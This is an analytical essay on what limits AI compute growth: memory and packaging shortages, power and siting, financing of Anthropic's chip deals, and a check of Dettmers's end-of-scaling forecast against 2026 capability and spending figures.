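If the quantity of chips matters more than further improvement of each one, the important question is what limits production. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes a supply chain that grows only as fast as its slowest part. TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest features.

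A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in 2025 as HBM and advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory on a shared base), not the processors themselves. By the end of 2025, HBM was perhaps the tightest limit. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the business.

The shortage spread to phones, cars and game consoles because the same companies make their memory, and prices rose in all of those industries in 2025. Memory costs kept rising in 2026 and disrupted NVIDIA's plans for its prefill chip and Rubin Ultra. Dettmers counts HBM among the exhausted features, but buyers want more of it than factories can produce, and its price is now one of the main obstacles to more performance per dollar.

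Electricity is the next limit. By late 2025, AI datacenters had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI systems doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts. Epoch now lists a site Amazon built for Anthropic at 1.1 gigawatts.

Better chips use less power per operation, but spending has grown faster than efficiency. According to Epoch, efficiency and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on chips still adds about the same power demand. A threefold rise in spending on new chips therefore requires roughly three times as much new power, whether or not the chips improve, and chips without a grid connection go unused.

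Finding suitable sites also takes time. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack spread 1.43 gigawatts over five projects with different developers. Each developer already had some of what its project needed, such as land with a large power connection, permits or equipment, and the developers could build in parallel.

Raising money was the easier part. Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, and Epoch has identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected to it, of which $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPUs. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

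Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. The best evidence is the other $4.5 billion, which investors lent without Broadcom's support at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest supported part, but this is only 13% of the total. For the rest, lenders relied on the credit of Broadcom, which profits from the sale and would be hurt by a fall in AI demand at the same time as its customer. Capital is available for now partly because suppliers are willing to take that risk.

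### Why growth in chip sales slowed

Growth in supply has nevertheless slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This slowdown seems to fit Dettmers's account well.

Separating spending from technology in the two figures suggests another explanation. NVIDIA's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023 and then grew about 70% a year, the same rate at which the big cloud companies have increased their investment.

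| | Growth in new computing power | Growth in spending | Implied growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | about 4 | 1.5 |
| Since 2024 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The chips' contribution hardly changed. Sales growth slowed because the first rush of buying after ChatGPT ended, and spending couldn't keep rising fourfold each year. This split between chips and spending is crude, since NVIDIA isn't the whole market and its sales include networking equipment, but the difference in spending growth is too large to disappear with better data. Some evidence points to a further slowdown since 2024, though Epoch says it isn't statistically significant and may reflect the pause before Rubin, whose sales weren't yet in the data.

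These figures describe yearly additions. The total stock grows faster when additions have recently surged, and Epoch AI estimated that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

The leading laboratories have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI's datacenter capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and its computing power grew about 17-fold. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together still used only 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers used less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems and smaller companies' models, among other things. A laboratory can therefore outbid other users for years before the total supply limits it.

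### The forecast after one year

In December 2025, Dettmers predicted that scaling had one or two years left. He thought Google's Gemini might signal a plateau, called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive, and wrote that 2026 and 2027 needed to go better.

By the available measures, AI capabilities kept improving rapidly in 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest time horizons. A time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Because the two task sets differ, the 27-fold increase isn't an exact measure of progress, but no plausible correction for the difference would show a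 plateau.

General capability scores also kept rising. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's public models rose 22 points a year, from 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 169.9 for Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5.2 later scored 179.4, and an unreleased model reached 186.3 in November. Anthropic tested its own models in their best configuration, which may inflate the scores but doesn't explain the increase.

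Construction also continued. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the record for computing capacity at a single site was doubling every seven months.

Dettmers could reply that he predicted the end of scaling, and that much of the progress since has come from software. Kaplan's statement partly supports this reply, but the evidence from pretraining is mixed. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than before, while improvement in capability scores hasn't sped up nearly as much. Larger runs or better data and methods may have caused the faster fall, and the published curves don't separate their effects.

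His warning that better research would turn hardware into a liability has proved less accurate. Research does seem to have produced larger gains than scaling, but it has so far made hardware more valuable. Rental prices rose because better models attracted more use and researchers wanted more chips for experiments.

OpenAI and Anthropic also expected a limit. They said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the rate at the time for only one or two more years before it outgrew their clusters. Most of that period has passed without a visible slowdown in capability gains, though the rate of scaling may have fallen without outsiders noticing.

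Dettmers's forecast runs until December 2027, but a slowdown next year wouldn't necessarily prove him right. If laboratories slow down by choice, hardware isn't the binding constraint during the pause. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss.

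### When spending has to stop growing

If progress takes exponentially more computing and the price of computing stops falling, spending has to grow exponentially, and nothing can take an exponentially growing share of the economy for long. This version of Dettmers's argument doesn't depend on the 2018 date or the one-year deadline.

This is right, and it describes the past better than Dettmers's account of roughly linear costs. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading systems doubled every year between 2019 and 2025, a 64-fold increase. Anthropic's yearly spending has risen about 90-fold since 2023. Rising budgets have contributed more than cheaper chips throughout this period, so the problem Dettmers predicts for the future already existed while GPUs were improving.

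Epoch expects investment in AI chips and datacenters to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output and 3% of American output. In June, it also expected the five largest cloud companies to start investing more than their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or borrow.

Suppose investment is $1 trillion in 2027, or 1% of world output, and can't exceed 10%. The ceiling is arbitrary but generous. The table shows when investment would reach it, ignoring economic growth.

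| Yearly growth in computing | Spending growth if chips improve 45% a year | Year it reaches 10% | Spending growth if chips stall | Year it reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 2031 | 2.5-fold | 2029 |
| 4-fold | 2.8-fold | 2029 | 4-fold | 2028 |

If chips stopped improving entirely, the limit would arrive less than two years sooner. Improvement of 45% a year is too slow to sustain growth of this kind, so the current pace ends around the turn of the decade with or without better GPUs.

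Epoch's forecast is similar but specifies which companies are affected. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing and grow by a third more each year than the industry, they double their share in 2.5 years and hold about 80% after five. From then on, they can grow only as fast as total supply. Maintaining fourfold annual growth would then require investment to more than double every year, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

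Growing AI revenue can delay the limit on spending, but it reaches a limit of its own around 2032. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion, about a thousandth of the world economy. If that revenue tripled every year, it would grow roughly tenfold every two years and match the size of today's world economy in about six. You and Bye use this calculation to show that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy, and they don't offer it as a forecast.

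Growth in computing wouldn't stop when spending levelled off, as Epoch points out, because companies would still add new chips to the ones they have. This is where the quality of chips would finally matter a great deal. Suppose yearly additions have been growing 2.5-fold, spending then stays constant, and no chips are retired. The total stock would grow as follows:

| Years of constant spending | Stock if chips stall | Stock if chips improve 45% a year |
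|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 2.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 5 | 4.0 times | 11.5 times |

After five years, developers would have nearly three times as much computing with improving chips as with stalled ones. The stock would then be growing 50% a year with improving chips and 18% with stalled ones, and the computing available for researchers' experiments would probably grow at similar rates. A stall would benefit owners in one way, because they could keep using old chips until they broke. Leading chips currently drop out of frontier training about four years after release because newer ones do the work more cheaply.
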